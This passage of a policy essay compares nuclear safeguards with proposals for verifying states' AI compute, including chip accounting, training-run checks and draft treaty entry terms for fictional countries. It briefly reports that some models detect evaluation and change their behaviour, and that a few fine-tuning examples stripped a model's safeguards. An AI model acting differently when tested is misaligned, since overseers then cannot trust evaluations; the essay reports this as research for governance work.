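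A regional inspectorate is a poor substitute for the Additional Protocol. ABACC sends a second team of inspectors to plants that Argentina and Brazil have declared, which makes mistakes and false entries less likely, but it does not give the IAEA a routine right to visit an undeclared warehouse. Brazil accurately told the 2026 conference that the IAEA consistently finds no diversion of "declared nuclear material", but this is the weaker of the IAEA's two conclusions.

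### Trust, cost and privilege

The clearest benefit of regional inspectors is trust, and Argentina and Brazil gained the most from it. In 1990 the two rivals would not join the NPT, but each was willing to admit the other's inspectors in return for the same access. Within eight years both had joined the treaty. ABACC was not the only reason, because both countries had already become democracies and wanted better access to foreign technology. Still, mutual inspection let them accept the IAEA without appearing to give in to the nuclear powers. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the IAEA, credits ABACC with "a key role in regional stability", according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*.

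The savings are less clear. A regional inspectorate lets the IAEA send fewer people to the region, which frees inspectors for other countries. But both agreements make each party pay for its own work, so the region's taxpayers fund a second set of inspectors. That may be worth the money for Europe, which has many large plants. For two small countries, it would be expensive relative to the few IAEA visits it saved, unless they also distrusted each other and so valued the extra inspections.

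Regional arrangements have been unfair to other states, but only to a limited degree. Euratom's members obtained lighter routine inspection because they could threaten to stay out of the NPT, while other states with equally clean records did not get the same terms. Japan's case and the equal-treatment clause in ABACC's agreement opened those terms to any state or region with a good enough safeguards system. But building one takes money and trained staff, so the offer is of little use to a poor country. The Additional Protocol has since narrowed the difference, because any state with a broader conclusion can receive fewer routine inspections, whether or not it belongs to a regional inspectorate.

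Partners might also protect each other. The best evidence of this is the 1968 uranium loss, which predates any IAEA role in Euratom's inspections. No comparable case is known since the two agreements took effect, though a successful cover-up would leave little evidence. Argentina and Brazil have supported each other more openly, in diplomacy, when exporters wanted to make the Protocol a condition of supply. The IAEA can catch a false measurement by taking its own, but it has no similar remedy when two governments support each other in refusing wider inspections.

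## What states could declare to an AI body, and how it could be checked

A safeguards agreement obliges a state to tell inspectors what nuclear material it has. As of December 2026, no treaty obliges a state to declare its compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes chiefly from specialised chips in data centres. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Four days earlier President Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

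Governments took some voluntary steps that autumn, but none requires a compute declaration. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports, but their mechanism for warning each other of serious incidents was not yet working in mid-November. By then the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

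Some national and regional laws already refer to compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such rules rely on figures that companies report themselves, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips. Under a treaty, governments would instead make the declarations, and outside inspectors would check them.

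### Why proposals start with compute

Governments worry about what a model can do, but they often learn this only after a developer has trained it. They can see the hardware earlier. Ansari gives three reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models: large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, exporters can withhold advanced chips, and anyone with the right records can add up the operations.

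Very few companies can make the chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59.

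The finished chips are also concentrated in a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. An AI body that copied the NPT and required inspections only of the less powerful states would therefore have little to inspect.

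Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At that rate, a site with 100,000 of them would need around 100 megawatts, plus cooling equipment.

### What a declaration could contain

The proposals differ in detail, but a state could make three kinds of compute declaration:

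| Subject | What the state would report | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Type, serial number, owner and location | Makers' sales records, customs records, counts on site |
| Data centres | Location, operator, power supply and number of chips | Building permits, satellite images, electricity records, visits |
| Large training runs | Dates, chips used and total operations | Records of chip use, power measurements, repeating part of the work |

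*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends starting with the chips, because inspectors might miss a secret data centre and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. The chip supply chain is narrow, so inspectors can start counting there, before the chips are dispersed.

The declaration would also have to identify large users, since a company can rent chips in another country. If each state listed only the chips on its territory, a country's total could look small while its companies trained large models abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,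 Bessent says*.

### Counting the chips

Chip accounting would use the same arithmetic as nuclear material accounting. Suppose that Norland, the invented country used earlier, joins an AI body and sends these figures for its first year:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Held at the start | 100,000 |
| Received | + 20,000 |
| Exported | − 5,000 |
| Scrapped | − 3,000 |
| Expected at the end | 112,000 |
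| Counted at the end | 111,500 |
| Missing | 500 |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They can be counted exactly and do not build up inside pipes as plutonium does, so measurement error cannot explain why 500 are missing. If each chip has a serial number, inspectors can also identify the missing ones and trace them through delivery notes and repair records. The explanation may be a clerical mistake or a theft, or the government may have moved the chips elsewhere.

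Inspectors would not have to examine every chip to detect fakes. Suppose Norland filled the gap with 500 dummy circuit boards, so that the total came out right. If inspectors tested 1,000 of the 112,000 at random, their chance of picking at least one dummy would be about:

1 − (1 − 500/112,000)^1,000 ≈ 99 per cent

The entries for exports and scrap need separate checks. Norland could report that it had scrapped 3,000 chips but keep them running in a warehouse, so inspectors would want to see the remains or watch the destruction. They could compare exports with the importing country's declaration, though in the OPCW's early years the two sides' reports of chemical shipments seldom matched.

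Site visits of this kind need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to show whether any leave the building. The obstacle is political, because governments and companies have to let the inspectors in.

A later method might reduce the number of visits by checking each chip's approximate location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 600 km away, because the signal had to go there and back. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area. But anyone who extracts the key can reply from another machine, and Scher and Thiergart expect chips to need better protection against tampering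 before inspectors could rely on this method.

### Finding what a state left out

Inspectors can find that a state's account balances and still miss chips that were never entered in it. If Norland had 110,000 chips when it joined but declared 100,000, it could report every later delivery honestly and the yearly count would still match its account. The IAEA faced the same problem with the initial reports of South Africa and North Korea.

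Sales records are a good way to check the opening figure. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It located far fewer, as the data centres it identified housed only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total. Epoch searched public sources for large sites, so inspectors with access to company records should do considerably better. Even so, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

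Some of the gap may come from smuggling. Gomes describes an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips, ten times Norland's discrepancy.

Satellite images can reveal large sites, mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this works reliably for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts and may fail for smaller ones. A government that wanted to hide 100,000 chips could put 5,000 in each of 20 buildings, which would draw only about 5 megawatts apiece. Electricity records might still show an odd pattern, unless the buildings had their own generators. But high power use alone does not prove that a building houses AI chips, since computers that simulate the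 climate or price financial products also use a lot of power for long periods.

People may be a better source of information about small sites than satellites are. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, and there are precedents, such as the exile group that revealed Iran's plant at Natanz.

The search for hidden chips matters most when a state joins. After that, if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a declared site, a state can build up a secret stock only by diverting deliveries or making its own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now because it would be too large and complex. An opening declaration that omits a large stock would therefore do lasting damage, while later declarations would be easier to verify.

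### Checking a training run

The number of chips limits how fast a state can train a model, but does not show whether it is training one. Suppose Norland puts 100,000 chips to work on one model. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that Norland gets 40 per cent of the maximum:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

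A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would then take:

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 145 days

Inspectors can also use the calculation to rule out a run. Even if the chips never waited, the cluster would need about 58 days for the run. If Norland can account for all but 30 days of the cluster's time in a year, that cluster cannot have completed the run alone. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". It works only if inspectors add up the unexplained time at all of a state's sites, since several could share a run. They also need the right top speed for the chips, which work faster with less precise numbers. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let its technical body restrict the precision of chip operations, partly to help tell AI work from other computing.

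How much the 500 missing chips matter depends on where the treaty sets its threshold. By the same calculation, at 40 per cent use they would take about 79 years to perform 5 × 10^26 operations, but only about 19 months to perform 10^25, the European threshold.

Norland's account of its chip time would come from its own data centres, so inspectors would need ways to test it. Cloud companies already record which customer used which chips, and for how long, for billing. Ansari considers these records usable now. But they do not cover companies that own their machines, and a customer can split a large job among several providers.

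Inspectors could also ask to repeat part of the declared work. A developer normally saves copies of a model during training. If inspectors start from one copy, run the next stretch of training themselves and get a matching result, they have good evidence that the record is accurate. But they would need a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

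It may be easier to make large training runs impractical than to recognise them. Chips exchange large amounts of data during training, to work out how to adjust the model, but very little when answering a customer in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any software.

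*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another method, which collects evidence about the traffic between the data centre and the outside world without relying on a processor that both sides would have to trust. The paper calls the result "raw evidence of compute use", and inspectors would still have to establish what the computing was for. They might, for example, repeat a sample of the declared tasks and compare the output with the recorded traffic.

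### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Politicians and researchers disagree about whether AI could have an agency like the IAEA. In September 2026 a candidate for UN secretary-general called for regulating AI similarly to nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The following month Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that such an agency was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

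The nuclear comparison is quite good for chips. Like uranium, they are physical objects that come from a limited number of suppliers, and inspectors can count them. The comparison is harder to apply to the models that developers train on them.

Plutonium leaves a state's stock when the state gives it away, but a developer that gives away a trained model still has it, and so does everyone who downloads it. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) have left the developer's control. Changing a model can also take very little computing. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to undermine a commercial model's safeguards, a change that no chip account would register.

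Defenders of the comparison can answer that a model has to exist before anyone can copy it, and that creating the most powerful ones takes a huge number of chips, as does running a model for millions of users. Scher and Thiergart add that strong security could keep a model's weights inside a data centre that inspectors watch. These are good reasons to control large training runs, but such controls do not help with models that anyone can already download.

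The use of a chip can also change without anybody moving it. A cluster may be used to answer customers' questions on Monday and to train a model on Tuesday. A government that wants to misuse an enrichment plant usually has to change the pipes or feed in extra uranium, which inspectors can find on their next visit. Occasional visits would catch much less misuse of chips. The 2025 draft treaty therefore provides for continuous monitoring at declared clusters, and notes that the IAEA also increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance. The precedent is only partial, because a monitor on a chip has to help work out what the chip is calculating, while an IAEA camera only has to show that nobody has opened a container.

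Progress in software causes a problem more slowly. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, whereas the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, though disputed, does not fall every year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computing needed halves every year. After two years, Norland's 145-day run would take 36 days on the same chips. After ten years, about 100 chips, few enough to fit in an ordinary building, could do it in roughly the original time.

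In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold. The panel could lower it when a model matched earlier ones with less computing. This would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would become unworkable before other parts of the system did. Monitoring of declared sites could continue at a lower threshold, though at greater cost.

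A fixed threshold can also cover too much. The computing used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so a threshold that covers only a few developers today may soon cover many ordinary projects. A panel would have to weigh that against the risk from more efficient training.

Most of the secrets that AI inspections could expose belong to private companies. Fear of industrial spying helped limit what nuclear inspectors could see. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the United States also rejected a proposed way of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it was concerned about proprietary information.

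Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the most detailed defence of the comparison and argues that governments have coped with worse problems. Nearly all states tell the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based nuclear weapons. Baker also quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of the agency leaking safeguards information. This record is reassuring about disclosing the location of data centres, but less so about allowing access to the models themselves, because a spy who copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas one who learns how a centrifuge hall works still has to build it.

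Baker argues more convincingly that nuclear inspections also started weak and grew stronger in stages. An AI body could begin with incomplete checks if its rules allowed it to extend them. Baker's optimism depends on preparation, including affordable inspection methods that protect secrets. Belfield accepts that the case for controlling compute would weaken if software became much more efficient or developers could easily spread training across many sites.

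An AI body could have complete records of a country's chips and computing and still not know whether the country's newest model was dangerous. The size of a training run is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and tests may not settle the matter. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) writes that some recent models can tell when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, and doubts that full access to weights and training records would solve this. Nuclear inspectors do not face this problem when they weigh plutonium.

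### What nobody has demonstrated yet

Checks on what the chips are doing are the least developed. Ansari reported that programs that sort computing jobs by power use, network traffic and similar signs had identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy on systems whose operators were not trying to deceive anyone. Nobody had systematically tested the programs against an operator who disguised training as something else, or published the rate of false alarms when inspectors rely on power use.

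The false-alarm rate matters because a large country may run thousands of jobs. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 10,000 harmless jobs, inspectors would have 100 false alarms to investigate and could easily miss a real violation among them. Researchers have begun to work on disguised training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), a paper on checking jobs by the electric current that chips draw, cites a set of recordings from Nvidia H200 chips. Some of the recordings contain training hidden inside jobs the operator had declared as ordinary service to users. Such recordings make a useful test, though a government with its own engineers might find better disguises.

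A meter inside each chip could count operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. Ansari found no working prototype of a meter secure enough for a treaty and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop one. Enough of the new chips would come into use about four years after that. If work began in January 2027, inspectors could start relying on the meters widely sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then the supply chain may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to install them.

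Ansari also argues that the goal should be to reveal tampering, not to achieve perfect security. The IAEA's seals can be broken, but it only needs them to show when somebody has broken them. A chip that revealed tampering could serve the same purpose, provided inspectors visited often enough to notice and the treaty treated a broken seal as a serious matter.

No two rival governments have tried any of these methods on each other's AI data centres. A trial at one site in each country would show whether inspectors could repeat a training run without seeing the model, and how often they raised false alarms. An AI body could check a state's chip numbers and large data centres fairly well, but until someone holds such a trial, it would have to trust much of what the state said about its training runs.

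## Writing the entry terms: a worked example for an AI body

A treaty creating an international AI body would have to settle when a state declares its chips, who may check the declaration, and what happens if it is late. The example below works through those choices for three fictional countries. The chip counts and deadlines are also fictional, and no government has proposed these terms.

Meridia has 2 million advanced AI chips in five very large data centres, one of which belongs to its armed forces. It also makes its own chips. Tavona has 60 chips in a university computer room. Norland, from the earlier examples, has 100,000 chips and belongs to the Northern Union, a group of five states whose own inspectors already visit data centres. Chip counts are in H100 equivalents. The treaty requires members to report any training run above 10^25 operations.

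Ansari warns that the published treaty proposals depend on technology that is not ready, such as secure meters inside chips. The terms here rely only on reading sales records, visiting buildings and counting chips, all of which inspectors could do now.

### Declaring before or after admission

The NPT required states to accept inspections only after they joined, and North Korea went more than six years without accepting them. Argentina and Brazil had full inspections in place before they joined, although nobody required them to.

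The strictest rule would admit a state only after inspectors had verified its declaration, which could take a long time. In South Africa, inspectors needed a year to report that the declaration seemed complete, even with a cooperative government and good records. An AI applicant would spend that time outside the treaty, free of its other duties. It would also have to reveal where its data centres are before it could see anyone else's declaration.

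A compromise is to require a short declaration for admission and check its accuracy afterwards. The state declares its total number of chips and the location of every site with more than 10,000, which is roughly the smallest size that satellites can find reliably. Tavona has no site that large, so it declares only its total. Before admission, the AI body's staff check only that the form is complete. Other governments can compare it with what they already know, and if Meridia leaves out a large site, it is in breach from its first day as a member.

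Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that most existing chips would come under control through declarations "required at agreement entry". The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under this draft, states make the declaration after joining. They have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and they update the register at least every 90 days. But the 120 days run from the agreement's entry into force, so a state that joins three years later has no usable deadline. The NPT has a separate rule for latecomers, and an AI treaty would need one too, so in the example every deadline runs from the day the state joins.

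### Inspection rights inside the treaty

Inspectors' rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention begin when a state joins, whereas the NPT requires a separate safeguards agreement first. Somalia's agreement took 54 years longer than the treaty allowed. The MIRI draft follows the Convention on the main point, because members accept continuous checks at declared sites when they join. A technical body chooses the methods.

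The example does the same. From day 0, inspectors may enter any declared site, count the chips and copy delivery records. A site arrangement then settles the details, such as which rooms need an escort. Until the arrangement is ready, inspectors follow a standard procedure in the treaty's annex, which gives them slightly wider access than the arrangement would. Meridia therefore has a reason to finish its arrangements, as states had under the 1971 model agreement.

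The military data centre is a harder case. North Korea kept inspectors out of two suspected waste stores partly by calling them military sites, so the treaty cannot exempt a site just because a state calls it military. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites, though according to its notes this may look unfair. In the example, Meridia can ask for such methods but cannot exclude the site from the count.

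Governments would have to negotiate all of this before anyone could join, which would probably add years. That delay is a serious drawback in a field that changes this fast, and a good reason to keep the annex short.

### A penalty that needs no vote

Neither the NPT nor the Chemical Weapons Convention automatically penalises a state for missing a deadline. The IAEA's refusal to draw conclusions about states with the old small quantities protocol seems a better model, because the agency didn't need anyone's consent to do it.

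The AI proposals differ on this choice. Under Gomes's proposal, a missed report would trigger "enhanced scrutiny", the equivalent of a special inspection. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council responds to a violation and can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so each could block a finding against itself.

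In the example, a state without a full register at the end of day 30 loses its vote and its access to technology that the body shares, such as safety tests and computing time. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA and the OPCW attract members by offering help with peaceful technology, so an AI body could plausibly have benefits worth withholding. The penalty takes effect without a vote, and members can lift it early only by a three-quarters majority, much as it takes three-quarters of the OPCW's council to stop a challenge inspection. Otherwise, the state regains its vote and access on the day the body receives its full register.

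Automatic penalties suit missed deadlines, which a clerk can check against a calendar. A board of member states has to decide whether Meridia is keeping its register honestly, because that takes judgement.

Such a rule could hurt harmless countries most. Many states that missed the chemical deadline were small or poor, and Tavona could lose its vote because one official was on leave. So Tavona's form should be very short, and the body's staff should offer to help before the deadline.

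### A light tier with a limit

The original small quantities protocol let each state judge for itself whether it qualified, and the IAEA could not check. Tavona's light tier limits paperwork to one page a year but lets inspectors visit.

The limit should depend on how long a country in the light tier would need for a training run that the treaty covers:

chips = operations in the run ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)

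At 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, the working speed assumed earlier for Norland, a run of 10^25 operations in one year takes:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 790 chips

A limit of 500 chips per country leaves some margin, since the run would then take about 19 months. The MIRI draft limits each cluster to 16 chips and bans runs above 10^24 operations. Its notes assume less precise arithmetic, at which a chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 chips would similarly need a long time, two years, to reach the banned size. Unlike the draft's cluster limit, a national limit also covers a government that spreads 5,000 chips over many small rooms.

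Satellites cannot find 500 chips, so exporters report each sale to the AI body, which keeps a running total for every country. A country leaves the light tier when an order would take its total past the 500-chip limit, before the chips arrive. Similarly, a state that plans a nuclear facility cannot use the revised small quantities protocol.

The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A 500-chip limit that fell at the same rate would be about 170 chips after one year and 56 after two. Tavona's university would then come under full inspection without buying any more chips. Keeping the limit at 500 would let the light tier cover increasingly capable systems. A yearly review could lower the limit gradually, and a country caught by a lower limit might have to supply the full register but receive only occasional visits.

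### Changing the rules later

The IAEA has been asking states one by one to accept the Additional Protocol since 1997, and dozens still have not. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes, which bind every member at the same time.

The MIRI draft goes much further. The head of its technical body can change the computing thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council can also amend the treaty for everyone. Other members may recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. This process is fast, but Norland and Tavona would be agreeing in advance to whatever two other governments later decided. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a milder precedent in the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the computing threshold without a full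 parliamentary vote.

The example separates two kinds of change. The board can alter numbers and methods, such as the light-tier limit or the way inspectors test for dummy chips, by a two-thirds vote, and the changes take effect for all members after 90 days. Letting inspectors enter new kinds of places or examine the models requires an amendment, which binds all members once three-quarters of them have ratified it. Some parliaments will dislike approving rules that the board can later change, but they would know in advance which rules those are.

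Exit terms also matter, because a member that cannot accept an amendment may leave. The NPT requires three months' notice. The 1991 US-Soviet START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons required six, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The MIRI draft would require twelve, and would oblige the departing state to remove or disable its large clusters under supervision. The longer notice would give other governments time to respond. The duty to remove or disable clusters looks much harder to enforce, since a government that is leaving in order to use its chips would be unlikely to give them up.

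### Accepting the Northern Union's inspectors

Norland would like the Union's inspectors to do most of the inspections. The MIRI draft gives regional inspectors no role, although it lets the United States and China run their own verification efforts, so the terms have to come from Euratom and ABACC. The AI body receives the Union's accounts, keeps its own right of entry and chooses for itself what to check.

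A small random sample is again enough to expose dummy chips. If 1,000 of Norland's 100,000 chips were dummies and the Union's inspectors had missed them or agreed to ignore them, the AI body would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one by testing 300 chips chosen at random.

Euratom's Additional Protocol took more than five years to enter into force because everyone waited for the last government to ratify. The example therefore gives the Union until day 180 to bring its arrangement into force, and the AI body's inspectors carry out all the inspections until it does. William Foster's American text of March 1967 had a similar fallback, which West Germany rejected, so the Union might resist this one too.

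The five Union members also share one light-tier allowance, as Euratom's members share one allowance of exempt material. With separate allowances, they could hold 2,500 chips between them under the lighter rules. Because a neighbour could lend chips to Norland for the day of a count, members report transfers in advance. The MIRI draft calls for 14 days' notice of any move, even within a country.

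### The timetable in days

| Day | What is due | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opening declaration, filed with the joining document | The state cannot join |
| 30 | Full register of chips, owners and sites, or one page for the light tier | No vote and no shared technology |
| 90 | First visit to every site with more than 10,000 chips | If the state refused entry, members stop selling it chips |
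| 180 | Site arrangements and any regional arrangement in force | Inspectors keep using the standard procedure |
| 365 | Comparison of the register with chip makers' sales records | The board can order more visits |
| Every 90 days after day 30, or yearly for the light tier | Updated register | The same as on day 30 |

Large sites come first because they matter most and are easiest to find. An appendix to the MIRI draft uses the same order but is stricter about the largest sites. States would register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100. They would have until the second year to register clusters of 16. The draft acknowledges that registering in stages gives a state more time to hide the smaller clusters.

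The three countries might then stand as follows:

| | Meridia | Tavona | Norland |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | No full register, so it is about to lose its vote | In the light tier, with its page filed | Register filed with the Union's help |
| After 180 days | Register filed on day 150 and vote restored; two site arrangements unfinished | One short visit, no problems | Union arrangement late, so the AI body's inspectors do the work |
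| After two years | All sites counted, but 40,000 chips in the sales records still missing | Under the full rules since it ordered 2,000 chips on day 500 | Union inspectors do most of the counting; no sign of missing chips |

Like the United States under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Meridia had trouble early on because it joined before it had a law requiring companies to report to the government. Meridia could have avoided this by passing the law first, and an automatic penalty would give its parliament a reason to do so.

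The 40,000 missing chips are 2 per cent of Meridia's stock, but at the same working speed they could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about a week. Tavona could not do as much with every chip it owns. The AI body therefore cannot say that Meridia's register is complete, even though inspectors have counted the chips at every declared site.

### Would the important states stay out?

Meridia has about 95 per cent of the three countries' chips. If strict terms kept it out, inspectors would have very little to inspect. West Germany and Japan did not join the NPT until they knew the inspection terms, and they got concessions. The United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, already says it opposes global regulation of AI.

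The proposals disagree about how many of the big holders a treaty needs. In 2024, Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely than one that included it, because of general rivalry, Chinese objections to chip export controls and Western fears of espionage. The MIRI draft treats both the United States and China as essential. In 2025, it estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

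MIRI also answers the worry about holdouts, arguing that a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could succeed without every country. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it. This is a fair answer for countries like Tavona and Norland, which import their chips, but it does not help much with Meridia, which can make its own.

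The Chemical Weapons Convention is better evidence that strict terms need not keep states out, since it has a fixed timetable and 193 members. But it required them to give up weapons that many no longer wanted, while governments are spending heavily to acquire AI. Access to its models and its military site, rather than a 30-day deadline, would probably deter Meridia from joining. The treaty could therefore set firm dates while allowing some flexibility in methods.

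It could also start smaller. The MIRI draft describes a possible route in which the United States and China exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, including data centre locations, and test inspection methods on each other before a wider treaty. If Meridia would join only under weak terms, admitting it would be better than leaving it out, provided that the other members could strengthen the terms later. Meridia would expect this and might demand a veto before it joined.

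### Penalties against a major power

The AI body could not force Meridia to do anything. Wasil and colleagues record that when Russia stopped inspections under New START, the United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but the inspections did not resume.

The MIRI draft lets members go as far as sabotage or military strikes to stop a dangerous project, as a last resort. Few governments would risk war with a nuclear-armed country over an incomplete register, so the threat of force hardly works as a penalty for breaking inspection rules.

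The penalties in the example are mild because they are limited to what the body can impose itself. Meridia might not care about losing its vote. It might also stop paying its dues, which would harm the body if it relied on them. Under the MIRI draft, the regular budget comes entirely from members of the Executive Council, the hardest states to penalise. Spreading the cost more widely would make the body less vulnerable but also leave it with less money.

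Even so, an automatic penalty has one advantage over a vote, which is that Tavona does not have to accuse Meridia in public, something it might not dare to do. Instead, Meridia has to ask three-quarters of the members if it wants to be excused.

### Leverage from the chip exporters

A few companies in a few countries make the advanced chips, and their governments can already refuse sales without a treaty. Belfield argues that their influence lasts because chips go out of date so quickly that a stockpile is soon of little use. His "Secure Chips Agreement" builds on this by allowing only states that an international agency had found compliant to import the most advanced chips. A state that failed could be reassessed once it complied.

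The MIRI draft has a similar condition of supply. Members can normally buy chips from each other, while outsiders are normally refused. Sales of the machines that make chips need the Council's consent even between members, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

For Tavona and Norland, the objection is right. They need imported chips, and the threat of losing them would probably influence them more than the threat of losing a vote. But exporters can drop their conditions when a sale matters enough, as the United States did with the Additional Protocol for Saudi Arabia. Supply conditions also put little pressure on a country that makes its own chips, and the exporting governments have no reason to inspect themselves.

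Taiwan is a special difficulty because its factories make most of the advanced chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. The MIRI draft suggests copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear plants, which the IAEA inspects under a three-way agreement that includes the United States.

The treaty and the exporters' rules could support each other if members sold chips only to states with an up-to-date register. Tavona would then have to submit its full register before receiving the 2,000 chips it ordered, just as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule requires a reactor buyer to have a safeguards agreement first.
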